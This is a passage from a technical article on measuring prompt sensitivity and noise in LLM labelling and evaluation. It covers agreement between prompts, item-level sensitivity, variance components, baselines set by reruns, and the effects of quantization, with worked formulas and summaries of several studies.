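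Those figures also change the comparison between the models. The larger model seems no more consistent than the smaller one with three answers, but it is clearly more consistent about whether a problem is present once "no" and "not documented" are merged. The change is especially clear for acute kidney injury, where the larger model's kappa was 0.40 lower than the smaller model's before the merger and 0.06 higher after it. Murin's explanation here swaps the two models. He writes that the smaller model's prompts disagreed about "no" and "not documented" on such flags and that the larger model's kappa was already high, but the larger model had the lower kappa until the merger.

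The prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. Their rules for "no" differ, although Murin describes them as three phrasings of the same task. If a patient had temporary delirium and no earlier dementia, two prompts require "no" for long-term cognitive impairment, while the third allows "no" or "not documented". If a note mentions a "palliative approach" but no consultation with the palliative care team, one prompt requires "no", while the other two state only that this doesn't count as a consultation. One prompt also tells the model to use "no" sparingly. A model that followed each prompt perfectly could still give different answers.

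### Reasons for admission

Disagreements over the 47 possible reasons for admission show a different pattern. Under the smaller model, the prompts often disagreed about whether to use a specific category or a general one, such as "obstetric" versus "other", or heart valve disease versus "other cardiac". They also split the same kind of case between "other symptoms" and "other infection". These clusters suggest what to clarify in the category descriptions, which an overall agreement rate of about 70% does not.

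Murin calls the questionnaire prompt the most specific of the three because it produced the tag "other" on 16.6% of notes, compared with 26.2% and 27.8% under the other two prompts. But it also produced "other symptoms" on 15.5% of notes, compared with 9.3% and 5.1%. Together, "other", "other symptoms" and "other infection" make up about a quarter of the tags under every prompt. The questionnaire prompt seems to have moved cases between general categories as much as it made the answers more specific.

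He also concludes that the choice of model affects the main reason for admission several times as much as the wording does. He bases this on the larger model, whose label seldom changed with the prompt. For the smaller model, changing the prompt changed the label on 26% to 32% of notes. Changing the model changed it on 46% to 48%, which is only about one and a half to two times as many. In the text, he also names the prose and questionnaire prompts (A and C) as the smaller model's least consistent pair, with 69.9% agreement, but the quotation and questionnaire prompts (B and C) had only 67.8%. With the larger model, B and C had the highest agreement, at 88.7%, but the three pairs were within 0.6 points of one another.

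### Rewriting a prompt from its disagreements

Before the main comparison, Murin used the cells to repair a prompt. On 150 notes, the questionnaire prompt often produced "no" where the other two prompts produced "not documented". An automated procedure gave the larger model this prompt with examples of the disagreements and asked for a new version. The procedure accepted a new version only if it kept all the form's fields, field names and permitted answers. It then ran the new prompt on the same notes and counted the disagreements again. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75. The final prompt includes warnings about four flags on which the model had used "no" too freely, for instance that a clear mind at discharge doesn't rule out earlier dementia.

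Murin could not have told what to rewrite from an agreement rate alone. But he judged success by agreement with the other two prompts, and no human checked which answers were correct. He also measured the reduction on the 150 notes that supplied the examples. He tested the final prompts on another 150 notes and found the same median kappa, 0.70, but he did not report the number of targeted disagreements there, or how the old prompt would have done. The figure of 68.6% comes from the 6,500 notes he processed after the rewriting, so "no" against "not documented" was still by far the most common disagreement.

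## The case for measuring items and sources of variance instead of pairs

The number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 with 20 prompts to 4,950 with 100, and the pairs overlap because each prompt appears in many of them. Some researchers also raise a more basic objection, that a team testing 30 wordings usually wants to know how much its labels depend on wording in general, and rarely how any two wordings differ. The 30 prompts are only a sample of those the team could have written.

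These researchers therefore study single items or sources of variation instead. Instability differs greatly between items. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each multiple-choice question in eight ways. Among questions with ten options, the model Jev changed its choice at a rate of 28–30% on easy questions and 65–67% on hard ones. All the other models also changed more choices on hard questions.

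### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica and colleagues had language models rephrase a task description until they had 30 versions, including the original. For each item x, let p_i(x) be the share of versions that produce label i. The item's *sensitivity* is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

sensitivity(x) = −(p_1(x) ln p_1(x) + … + p_K(x) ln p_K(x)) / ln K

The score is 0 if all versions produce the same label and 1 if all K possible labels appear equally often. The published scores for the TREC questions are consistent with K = 7, which counts the six answer types plus N/A. With K = 7, a 29-to-1 split between two labels scores 0.08 and a 15-to-15 split scores 0.36.

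Their second measure, *consistency*, compares two items x and x′ that have the same correct label:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ (|p_1(x) − p_1(x′)| + … + |p_K(x) − p_K(x′)|)

The part after the minus sign is the total variation between the two sets of vote shares. If one question gets the label "number" in all 30 versions, and another gets "number" in 18 and "description" in 12, their consistency is 0.6. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires correct labels, because it compares items within a class. A model that always gives the same label still has perfect consistency and zero sensitivity.

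On TREC, two open models from 2023 and 2024 got these averages. The last column is practically the same as accuracy:

| Model | Prompt contains | Sensitivity | Consistency | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | label names | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3 70B | label descriptions | 0.141 | 0.694 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3 70B | one example per label | 0.095 | 0.686 | 0.846 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | label names | 0.223 | 0.657 | 0.736 |
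| Mixtral 8x7B | label descriptions | 0.182 | 0.709 | 0.728 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | one example per label | 0.166 | 0.640 | 0.744 |

Adding examples made both models less sensitive to rewording but hardly changed their accuracy. The averages don't show how widely stability varied between questions, some of which remained very unstable for Llama 3 even with examples.

Errica and colleagues sorted the questions by Llama 3's sensitivity when the prompt gave only the label names. The ten least stable, with scores from 0.54 to 0.67, all asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. TREC counts dates as numbers, which the prompt didn't mention. After the researchers added a sentence saying so, the number of correct labels for these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Sensitivity fell on all ten, though only from 0.61 to 0.54 on a question about John F. Kennedy's election, which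 Llama 3 still mislabeled under half of the wordings. The results cover only these ten questions, so the added sentence may have improved or worsened the labels on others. The researchers could find the problem without correct labels, but they had to know how TREC classifies dates to fix it.

This search would miss a question that gets the same wrong label under every wording, because the question's sensitivity is 0, but consistency can be used to find it. Errica and colleagues noticed five questions with the correct label "entity" that resembled one another but not the others in the class. Three asked about colours, and Llama 3 had labelled these correctly under 0, 3 and 0 of the 30 wordings. Once the prompt stated that colours are entities, Llama 3 labelled all three correctly every time.

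They found this group in a square grid of consistency scores that looks much like an agreement matrix. But its rows and columns are items, so it shows which questions the model treats alike and can't show which prompts differ.

### How pairs and items are linked

Item scores and pairwise rates come from the same labels, and one formula links them. Suppose that P prompts label an item and v_i of them choose label i. Of the P(P − 1)/2 pairs of prompts, v_i(v_i − 1)/2 agree on label i. The share of pairs that disagree is therefore

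1 − (v_1(v_1 − 1) + … + v_K(v_K − 1)) / (P(P − 1))

The votes add up to P. Writing s_i = v_i / P for the vote shares simplifies this to

share of disagreeing pairs = P/(P − 1) × (1 − (s_1² + … + s_K²))

If two of three prompts yield "toxic" and one yields "harmless", the squared shares add up to 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The formula gives 3/2 × (1 − 5/9) = 2/3, which is correct because two of the three pairs of prompts disagree.

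The average of this score over all items equals the average of the matrix's off-diagonal cells, since both are calculated from the same disagreements. In the moderation example, the three pairs of prompts disagree on 58, 66 and 81 messages. That makes 205 disagreements in 3,000 comparisons, or 6.8%, whether one adds them by pair or by message. Counting votes is quicker when there are many prompts.

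The two methods break the average down differently. Like Fleiss' kappa, item scores can't show which prompt causes the disagreement. If three prompts split two to one on 30 of 100 messages, the item scores are the same whether prompt C is always the odd one out or each prompt is the odd one out on ten messages. In the second case, every pair disagrees on 20% of the messages.

If three prompts give three different labels to 20 of 100 messages and agree on the other 80, every pair of prompts disagrees on 20% of the messages. The matrix is the same if one prompt's label differs from the other two on 30 messages, with each prompt differing on 10. Only the item scores distinguish the 20 highly unstable messages in the first case from the 30 in the second.

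Sensitivity uses the same vote shares, but because it is an entropy, its average can't be calculated from the agreement matrix. It also gives more weight to the number of different labels than pairwise disagreement does. If 30 prompts split 15 to 15 between two labels, 52% of the pairs disagree and sensitivity is 0.36. If they split 21, 3, 3 and 3 among four labels, slightly fewer pairs disagree (50%), but sensitivity is 0.48.

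### Items, prompts, interactions and reruns

Like the split into quantity and allocation, *variance components* distinguish a prompt that flags more messages overall from one that flags different messages. The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests. Write 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "harmless". Each label is then the sum of an overall average and four deviations:

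- The *item* effect is high for messages that most prompts call toxic.
- The *prompt* effect is high for a wording that flags more messages than the others.
- The *interaction* covers messages that a particular wording treats differently from what its general strictness would predict.
- The *rerun* effect is the change when the same prompt labels the same message again.

If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a single label. Separating the interaction from the rerun effect takes at least two runs per prompt.

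Researchers often care about an average, such as the share of toxic messages, more than about single labels. With N items, V prompts and R runs of each prompt, the variance of the average is

item/N + prompt/V + interaction/(N × V) + rerun/(N × V × R)

where each word stands for the variance of that effect. Labelling more messages never reduces the second term. Suppose that a model flags about 15% of messages, that the item variance is 0.100 and the prompt variance 0.001, and that interaction and rerun together add 0.030. With one run per prompt, the shares are:

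| What is measured | Item | Prompt | Interaction and rerun | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single label | 76% | 1% | 23% | – |
| Average of 200 messages, one prompt | 30% | 61% | 9% | 4.1 points |
| Average of 10,000 messages, one prompt | 1% | 99% | 0.3% | 3.2 points |
| Average of 200 messages, four prompts | 63% | 32% | 5% | 2.8 points |

The last design takes 800 model calls and is more precise than the one that takes 10,000. The table also shows that "the share of variance due to the prompt" can mean very different things.

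Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the variance of an average. In one experiment, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using five wordings of the prompt and eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' differences over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, meaning that the same rewording changed the judges' strictness by different amounts. The estimates imply that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgments per answer. Running the whole experiment would require 120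 times as many and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

Messing also simulates what happens when researchers ignore these terms, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the average for that one judge and prompt.

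On 200 questions from MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many of its answers were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so a single faulty prompt can determine the result.

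### Why two papers disagree about MMLU

The 2.7% seems to conflict with *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt. The study made changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos, extra quotation marks, emotional phrases and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was right or wrong. Over all benchmarks, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the six open models tested, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

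Most of the conflict probably arises because the shares describe different quantities. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, in which the interaction counts in full, while Messing uses an average over 200 questions and four prompts, in which the interaction almost disappears. Romanou and colleagues' prompt share also includes the interaction and the rerun effect. Because they ran each condition only once, they call this share an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. Typos and stray quotation marks may also affect answers more than rewording does.

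For one model on one benchmark, the brittleness score, which is the prompt's share of the total variance, is approximately 1 minus Fleiss' kappa. If a share s of the variants gets a question right, the variance of the results for that question is s(1 − s). With many variants, two of them disagree on right or wrong at a rate of about 2s(1 − s), so the prompt part of the variance is about half the observed disagreement. The total variance, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is half the disagreement expected by chance. Dividing the prompt part by the total therefore gives approximately the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, which is 1 minus kappa.

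A steadier model can therefore get a worse score. If a model is 95% accurate and two variants disagree on 5% of its results, its brittleness score is about 0.05 / 0.095 = 53%. A model with 50% accuracy and twice as many disagreements gets 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that prompt effects dominate on MMLU partly because many models can already answer most of its questions. The score is then a poor guide to how often answers change, which the disagreement rate measures.

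### Systematic differences between models

The same analysis works when the conditions are models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) used the same prompts to have seven models score transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and integrity. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, and some models scoring higher than others overall accounted for 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% came from how particular models scored particular calls, including any rerun noise.

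The calls' share was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for integrity. It was lowest, at 4%, for the number of specific terms, such as names and dates, divided by the total number of words, even though this measure should have left little room for interpretation. The models found very different numbers of specific terms, and their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true length to more than twice it. Replacing these totals with the correct ones raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

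Separating the components shows what averaging over models can fix. If one model gives every call a higher score, this doesn't affect the ranking of the calls, but it does affect the scores themselves. Boustanifar and Mansouri therefore calculate two reliabilities for the seven-model average, using the estimated variances:

for rankings: call / (call + residual/7)

for score levels: call / (call + model/7 + residual/7)

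For uncertainty, the first is 0.90 and the second is 0.65. A researcher could use the average to find the calls with the most uncertainty, but should be careful about comparing its level with one from a study that used other models.

### When prompts are not a sample

Treating prompts as a sample makes sense only if any of them could replace another. Messing therefore requires variants to keep the same rubric and answer format. Murin's three hospital prompts would not meet this requirement because they give different rules for answering "no", so averaging over them would mix answers to slightly different questions.

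Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend analysing each value of a setting separately if the published result names that setting, as in "accuracy with two examples". If the result doesn't name the setting and its values are interchangeable, researchers can average over them. Li and Ni tested models on the science questions of ARC-Easy with 16 combinations of wording and option order. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two examples, Qwen led by 16.6 points. Averaging these two results gives Qwen a lead of 6.4 points, which hides the reversal.

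Even when prompts are interchangeable, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary across prompts in general. If the average scores of different wordings follow a normal distribution and other noise is negligible, a prompt variance estimated from five wordings has a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 20 wordings, the interval still runs from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate. The tried prompts are indeed only a sample, but generalizing from them requires many more prompts than most studies use.

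Item scores also need several prompts. Li and Ni measured how reliably one combination of wording and option order ranks questions by difficulty. Reliability here is the share of the differences between questions that would reappear under another combination, and it was at most 0.65 for every model. If one combination has reliability r, the average of K combinations has reliability

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

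Four combinations would therefore reach at most 0.88, and all 16 at most 0.97. A list of the hardest questions based on one prompt would change noticeably if a different prompt were used.

### When all variants must agree

Some uses need a stricter measure than an average. If a user can write a request in any of eight formats, a platform may want the label to be the same in all eight. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, call this *setwise consistency*, which counts an item as consistent only if every variant produces the same answer. They made eight formats by changing the capitalisation of field names such as "Question" and the spaces around them, without changing the wording of the question itself.

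GPT-4o's answer changed in at least one format on 7% of everyday-knowledge questions and 18% of law questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 10% of the everyday-knowledge questions. With four solved examples added to its prompt, that share rose to 51%, while accuracy fell only from 75% to 68%.

These figures look high compared with pairwise disagreement rates partly because the criterion is stricter. An item fails if one of eight formats gives a different answer, even though only seven of its 28 pairs disagree. The average disagreement between two formats could therefore be as low as a quarter of the setwise figure, or about 1.8% for GPT-4o on everyday knowledge.

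A setwise result also depends on the number of variants. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each wording independently gives a message its usual label 95% of the time. Two wordings then agree 90.5% of the time, but eight all agree only 66% of the time, and 32 only 19%. When Kang and colleagues used 32 formats, GPT-4o's inconsistency on everyday-knowledge questions rose from 7% to 15%. The new formats also included indentation and bulleted lists, so both their number and their type may have contributed. Setwise results are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same variants. One broken prompt can also make almost every item count as inconsistent.

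People don't always pass this test either. Kang and colleagues showed three graduate students true-or-false questions in all eight formats. One student never changed an answer, and another changed answers on 1.3% of the questions. The third changed answers on 16.3%, but formatting was probably not the cause, because the figure was 23.8% when the same student saw the questions eight times in one format. Under a strict criterion, every lapse of attention counts as an inconsistency, and so does every random change between a model's runs.

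*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to correct answers. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each built from an original question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the related questions, the same five averaged 86% (80.5% to 92.4%). A model that always gives the same wrong answer fails this criterion but passes setwise consistency. All five top models could solve every family in at least some of their tries, so their failures come from unreliability more than from a lack of ability.

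## Telling systematic disagreement from random variation

In the moderation example, replacing prompt A with prompt B changes the label on 5.8% of the messages, but running prompt A again changes 2.4%. So a dark cell in the agreement matrix, where two prompts disagree often, doesn't prove that the wording matters.

### Subtracting the rerun baseline

Suppose that prompt A gives a message the label i with probability p_i, that prompt B does so with probability q_i, and that all runs are independent. The probabilities that two runs give different labels are then:

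A and B: 1 − (p_1 q_1 + … + p_K q_K)

A and A again: 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

B and B again: 1 − (q_1² + … + q_K²)

*Excess disagreement* is the disagreement between A and B minus the average of their two rerun baselines. The 1s cancel, and the remaining terms form a sum of squares:

excess = ½ × ((p_1 − q_1)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²)

The excess is half the squared distance between the two prompts' answer probabilities, averaged over all messages. It is zero only if the two prompts give the same probabilities for every message, although an estimate from a few runs can fall slightly below zero by chance. All three prompts in the example have a rerun baseline of 2.4%, so the excess is 3.4 percentage points for A and B, 4.2 for A and C, and 5.7 for B and C.

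The excess sums the squared differences between the prompts' flagging probabilities, so it can understate how many messages the wording affects. A message that A always flags and B never flags adds 1. If A flags a message 90% of the time and B flags it 60% of the time, the two prompts disagree on it 42% of the time, while reruns of the same prompt disagree 33% of the time on average, so the message adds only 0.09. The excess of 34 messages between A and B could come from 34 complete reversals, or from about 100 messages on which the probabilities differ by nearly 60 percentage points.

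### Noise, one-way shifts and item-specific changes

Three things can darken a cell, and the excess and the cross-table together help to tell them apart:

| Cause | Excess disagreement | Cross-table |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun noise | about zero | symmetric on average |
| One-way shift | above zero | lopsided |
| Item-specific changes | above zero | can be symmetric |

Prompts A and B show a one-way shift, mostly from "unclear" to "acceptable". Between A and C, equal numbers of messages move in each direction between any two labels, but the prompts disagree on 66 messages, compared with 24 for two runs of A. This excess over the rerun level is larger than the one for A and B. Prompt C might, for example, be more lenient about sarcasm and stricter about insults to groups. The same messages would then change label on most runs, even though the totals stay the same. A symmetric table is therefore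 no evidence that the changes are random.

McNemar's test can check whether an excess is larger than chance would produce. Prompt B changed 58 labels from the first run of A, and the second run of A changed 24. If B were just another run of A, then whenever only one of the two changed a message's label, it would be equally likely to be B or the rerun. This happened for at most 58 + 24 = 82 messages, and B changed 34 more of them than the rerun did. The test statistic is therefore at least 34² / 82 = 14.1, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 attempts. For A and C, the statistic is at least 42² / 90 = 19.6.

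### Ten models and a reversed scale

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, applied this test to ten models. Each model graded 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. In one prompt, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 "very positive", and in the other the numbers ran the opposite way. The researchers converted the numbers back into grades before comparing them. At a temperature of 0.7, the following shares of sentences changed grade:

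| Model | Same prompt twice | Scale reversed | Difference in points | Above noise (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% | 12.5 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% | 12.5 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% | 11.5 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 10.5 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | 8.5 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | yes |
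| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 5.0 | no |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% | 2.0 | no |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 2.0 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | 1.5 | no |

Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's changes also occur when the prompt stays the same, so without the reruns it would look like the model most sensitive to the reversal. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 both show a difference of five points, but only GPT-5.4's is significant, because DeepSeek's reruns are much noisier. GPT-5.4's result (p = 0.022) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. With 200 sentences, a non-significant result is weak evidence against a small effect.

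Wang and colleagues argue that the other four models are sensitive to the reversal too, because it changed 8.5% to 19.5% of every model's grades at temperature 0. They assume that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is often untrue.

### When two models disagree mostly by chance

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar division for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using tests on which each answer scores 1 or 0. *Prediction noise* is the variance that arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Data noise* is the variance that arises because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions, some of which suit one model better than the other.

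The prediction variance corresponds closely to the rerun baseline, and the data variance to the excess. If two models get a question right with probabilities p and q, the prediction variance of the difference between their scores is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Two runs of the first model disagree about right and wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average of the two baselines equals the prediction variance. The data variance is the excess minus the square of the models' difference in accuracy, and this square is usually small.

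At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise (variation between reruns on the same question) was larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions) on most tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model and problem, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, which makes its variance less than a quarter as large. For two models of similar accuracy, reruns alone would therefore account for roughly 80% or more of the disagreement about which problems they get right, so one run of each model is weak evidence of which problems one model handles consistently better than the other.

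### Reruns beside rewordings

Three studies of labelling and judging show how much the conclusion depends on having both kinds of comparison.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had models decide whether a text supports a thesis, opposes it or, in one of two collections, makes no argument. They used four prompts at a temperature of 0.6 and, except with GPT-5.2, ran each prompt three times on every text. For models larger than Llama 8B, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was typically above 0.8, which they call very good agreement. But at a kappa of 0.8, two runs would still disagree on about 12% of the texts if the model used the three labels about as often as the human annotators did.

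The study reports the prompts' effects on accuracy but not how often two prompts disagree, so the excess remains unknown. A simple vote over the four prompts raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points on one collection and 2.6 on the other. Pietroń and colleagues attribute the gain to the variation in the prompts, but a vote over four runs of one prompt would also remove some random errors. Without comparing the two votes, it isn't clear how much the different wordings contributed.

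In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured agreement both between different wordings of a prompt and between repeated runs of the same wording. Five models rated texts under five wordings of each prompt at a temperature close to 0. On 100 items per model, five runs of the same prompt had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Between wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the main results, although the text also gives 0.24. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa between identical runs fell to 0.39. At that temperature, a kappa of 0.39 between wordings that were each run once could come entirely from rerun noise.

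*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a judge at temperature 0 to assign two kinds of label. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.95 for reruns, and 0.68 and 0.72 for a reworded prompt. It fell to 0.57 and 0.55 when neutral codes replaced the label names, with the definitions unchanged. The judge then never used the code for "posed but open". The complete disappearance of a label is a clear sign of a systematic change, and chance is an unlikely explanation because agreement between reruns was so high.

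### What temperature 0 hides

A computer rounds its results as it adds numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a server, that order can depend on which other requests the model is processing at the same time. At temperature 0, a difference in the last digit can change the model's choice of token if two tokens are almost equally probable.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small Qwen3 model on 3,380 test items at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Restarting the software changed 24.6% of generated texts and 3.0% of final answers, and switched 1.4% of results between right and wrong. Sending the same requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.0%, 3.6% and 1.7%. In one maths problem, turning on a feature that should not affect the output added one word partway through the solution, and the final answer changed from 26 to 13. With software that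 always adds numbers in the same order, reruns were identical on every item.

Even when reruns are identical, the excess of disagreement between prompts over disagreement between reruns can be misleading. Suppose the model's probability of labeling a message "violating" rather than "acceptable" is 55% under prompt A and 45% under prompt B. At temperature 1, A and B disagree 50.5% of the time and reruns of either prompt disagree 49.5% of the time, so the excess is one percentage point. At temperature 0, A always produces "violating" and B always produces "acceptable", so reruns never disagree and the excess is 100 points, although the underlying probabilities still differ by the same 10 points.

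Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise barely changed. Lowering the temperature therefore makes disagreement more reproducible, but not necessarily less frequent.

### Items close to a tie

Most labels that change under small disturbances belong to *near-tie items*, for which the model's first and second choices are almost equally probable. In Rane's experiment, the 10% of items with the smallest margins between the two choices accounted for 70% of the results that changed with features that should not affect the output. The labels of these items would probably change under almost any new wording, so their changes are weak evidence about a particular prompt.

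Changes on confidently labelled items are more informative than changes on near-ties. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and varied the way the computer ran them. When a variation affected only the arithmetic, labels changed only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. In some models, adding filler to make texts equally long changed the input itself by shifting the position numbers attached to the words, and labels then changed across a wide range of confidence. If a new prompt mainly changes the labels of near-tie items, general sensitivity could explain the changes. If it also changes many confident labels, the wording has probably altered how the model interprets the task.

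### Why a fixed seed doesn't help

Fixing the random seed can make reruns identical, but the labels still depend on which seed the researcher chose. Wang calls the method brittle because it works only with exactly the same model. Similarly, it fails across prompts because a new wording changes the probabilities, and once two answers differ by a word, the model uses the same random numbers to sample from different candidates.

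When the answer is a single word, a shared seed can make the subtraction meaningless. Suppose the software chooses "violating" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.60 under A, or below 0.58 under B. With a shared seed, both prompts use the same number, so their labels differ only 2% of the time. Independent reruns of either prompt differ about 48% of the time, so subtracting this baseline gives an excess of −46 points. The formula requires independent runs, so each run needs a different seed.

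### Trivial rewordings as a reference

Almost any rewording will change the labels of some near-tie items, so it is more useful to test whether a prompt changes more labels than a trivial rewording would. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for studies of bias in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

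They then re-examined an earlier study in which two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language more uncertain or made it more colourful. These four kinds of edit gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling of the original text did. But in 12 of those 14, the edit had no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

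Part of this drop may occur because the tests use different measures and are not equally strict. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too demanding. The method still detects strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the answer 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one.

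Heavier rewriting also changes more answers. As the share of changed words and word pieces rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one of the questions rose from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to make each paraphrase change about as much text as the edit it was compared with.

The moderation team could do the same with 19 trivial rewordings of prompt A, each about as far from A as prompt B is. If B were just another trivial rewording, it would disagree with A more than all 19 others do only one time in 20. If several of the 19 also disagree with A on about 5.8% of the messages, the dark cell reflects the model's general sensitivity to rewording, and switching to B would change about as many labels as those trivial rewordings do.

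### A baseline for a worse model

A model that makes more errors usually also contradicts itself more. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tried to separate the two effects in two small Qwen3 models, which answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. Compressing the smaller model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 49.4% to 35.1% and increased how often two orders led to different answers from 41.6% to 64.1%.

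For comparison, they imagined taking the original model's answers and replacing a share r of them with random choices among the four options, until accuracy fell to the same level:

r = (49.4 − 35.1) / (49.4 − 25) = 0.59

Both answers to a question survive with probability (1 − r)² and then differ as often as before. Otherwise at least one is random, and the two differ three quarters of the time. If F is the original flip rate, the expected rate is

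(1 − r)² × F + ¾ × (1 − (1 − r)²)

This gives a baseline of 69.2%, about five points above the compressed model's actual flip rate. The larger model's rate was also about five points below its baseline, so neither model flipped more often than its loss of accuracy would suggest. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak, because real models often repeat the same wrong answer and so flip less than the baseline assumes.

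The flip rate also failed to reveal an obvious systematic fault. The smaller compressed model chose the first option 78% of the time. About 53% of its answers would have to move to spread them evenly over the four positions, while the baseline predicts only 6%. A strong bias can therefore be present even when the disagreement rate is no higher than random errors would produce.

### The noise floor of compressed models

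Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured several kinds of noise separately. They tested Clef-flash and Clef, two models that choose from a fixed list of options, on the same 2,400 decisions. An *engine* is the software that runs the model, a *batch* is a group of requests processed together, and a *kernel* is a small program for one part of the calculation. The table gives the number of decisions that changed, with a range where they tested several versions:

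| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Only a restart | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Engine | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Compression to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than any source of noise did. For 8-bit compression, the conclusion depends on the baseline. One 8-bit version of Clef-flash changed 21 decisions, while restarting the uncompressed model on the same engine changed none. The 21 changes look like noise only when compared with the 20 that a restart changed in a 4-bit version. A baseline should therefore come from the conditions under comparison, not from the noisiest system in the study.

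A single rerun can also give the wrong baseline. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of Clef a third time, the third run differed from the second on four decisions and from the first on 22. Rane found that pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 results. An automatic check that used the pair with the fewest differences as its baseline rejected a run in which nothing had changed.

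On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Clef changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 became wrong, 430 became right and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. Changing only the engine altered about 156 answers, so noise can't explain most of the 1,000. Like the exchanges between prompts A and C, these changes nearly cancel out in accuracy but are still systematic.

### Settling a particular case

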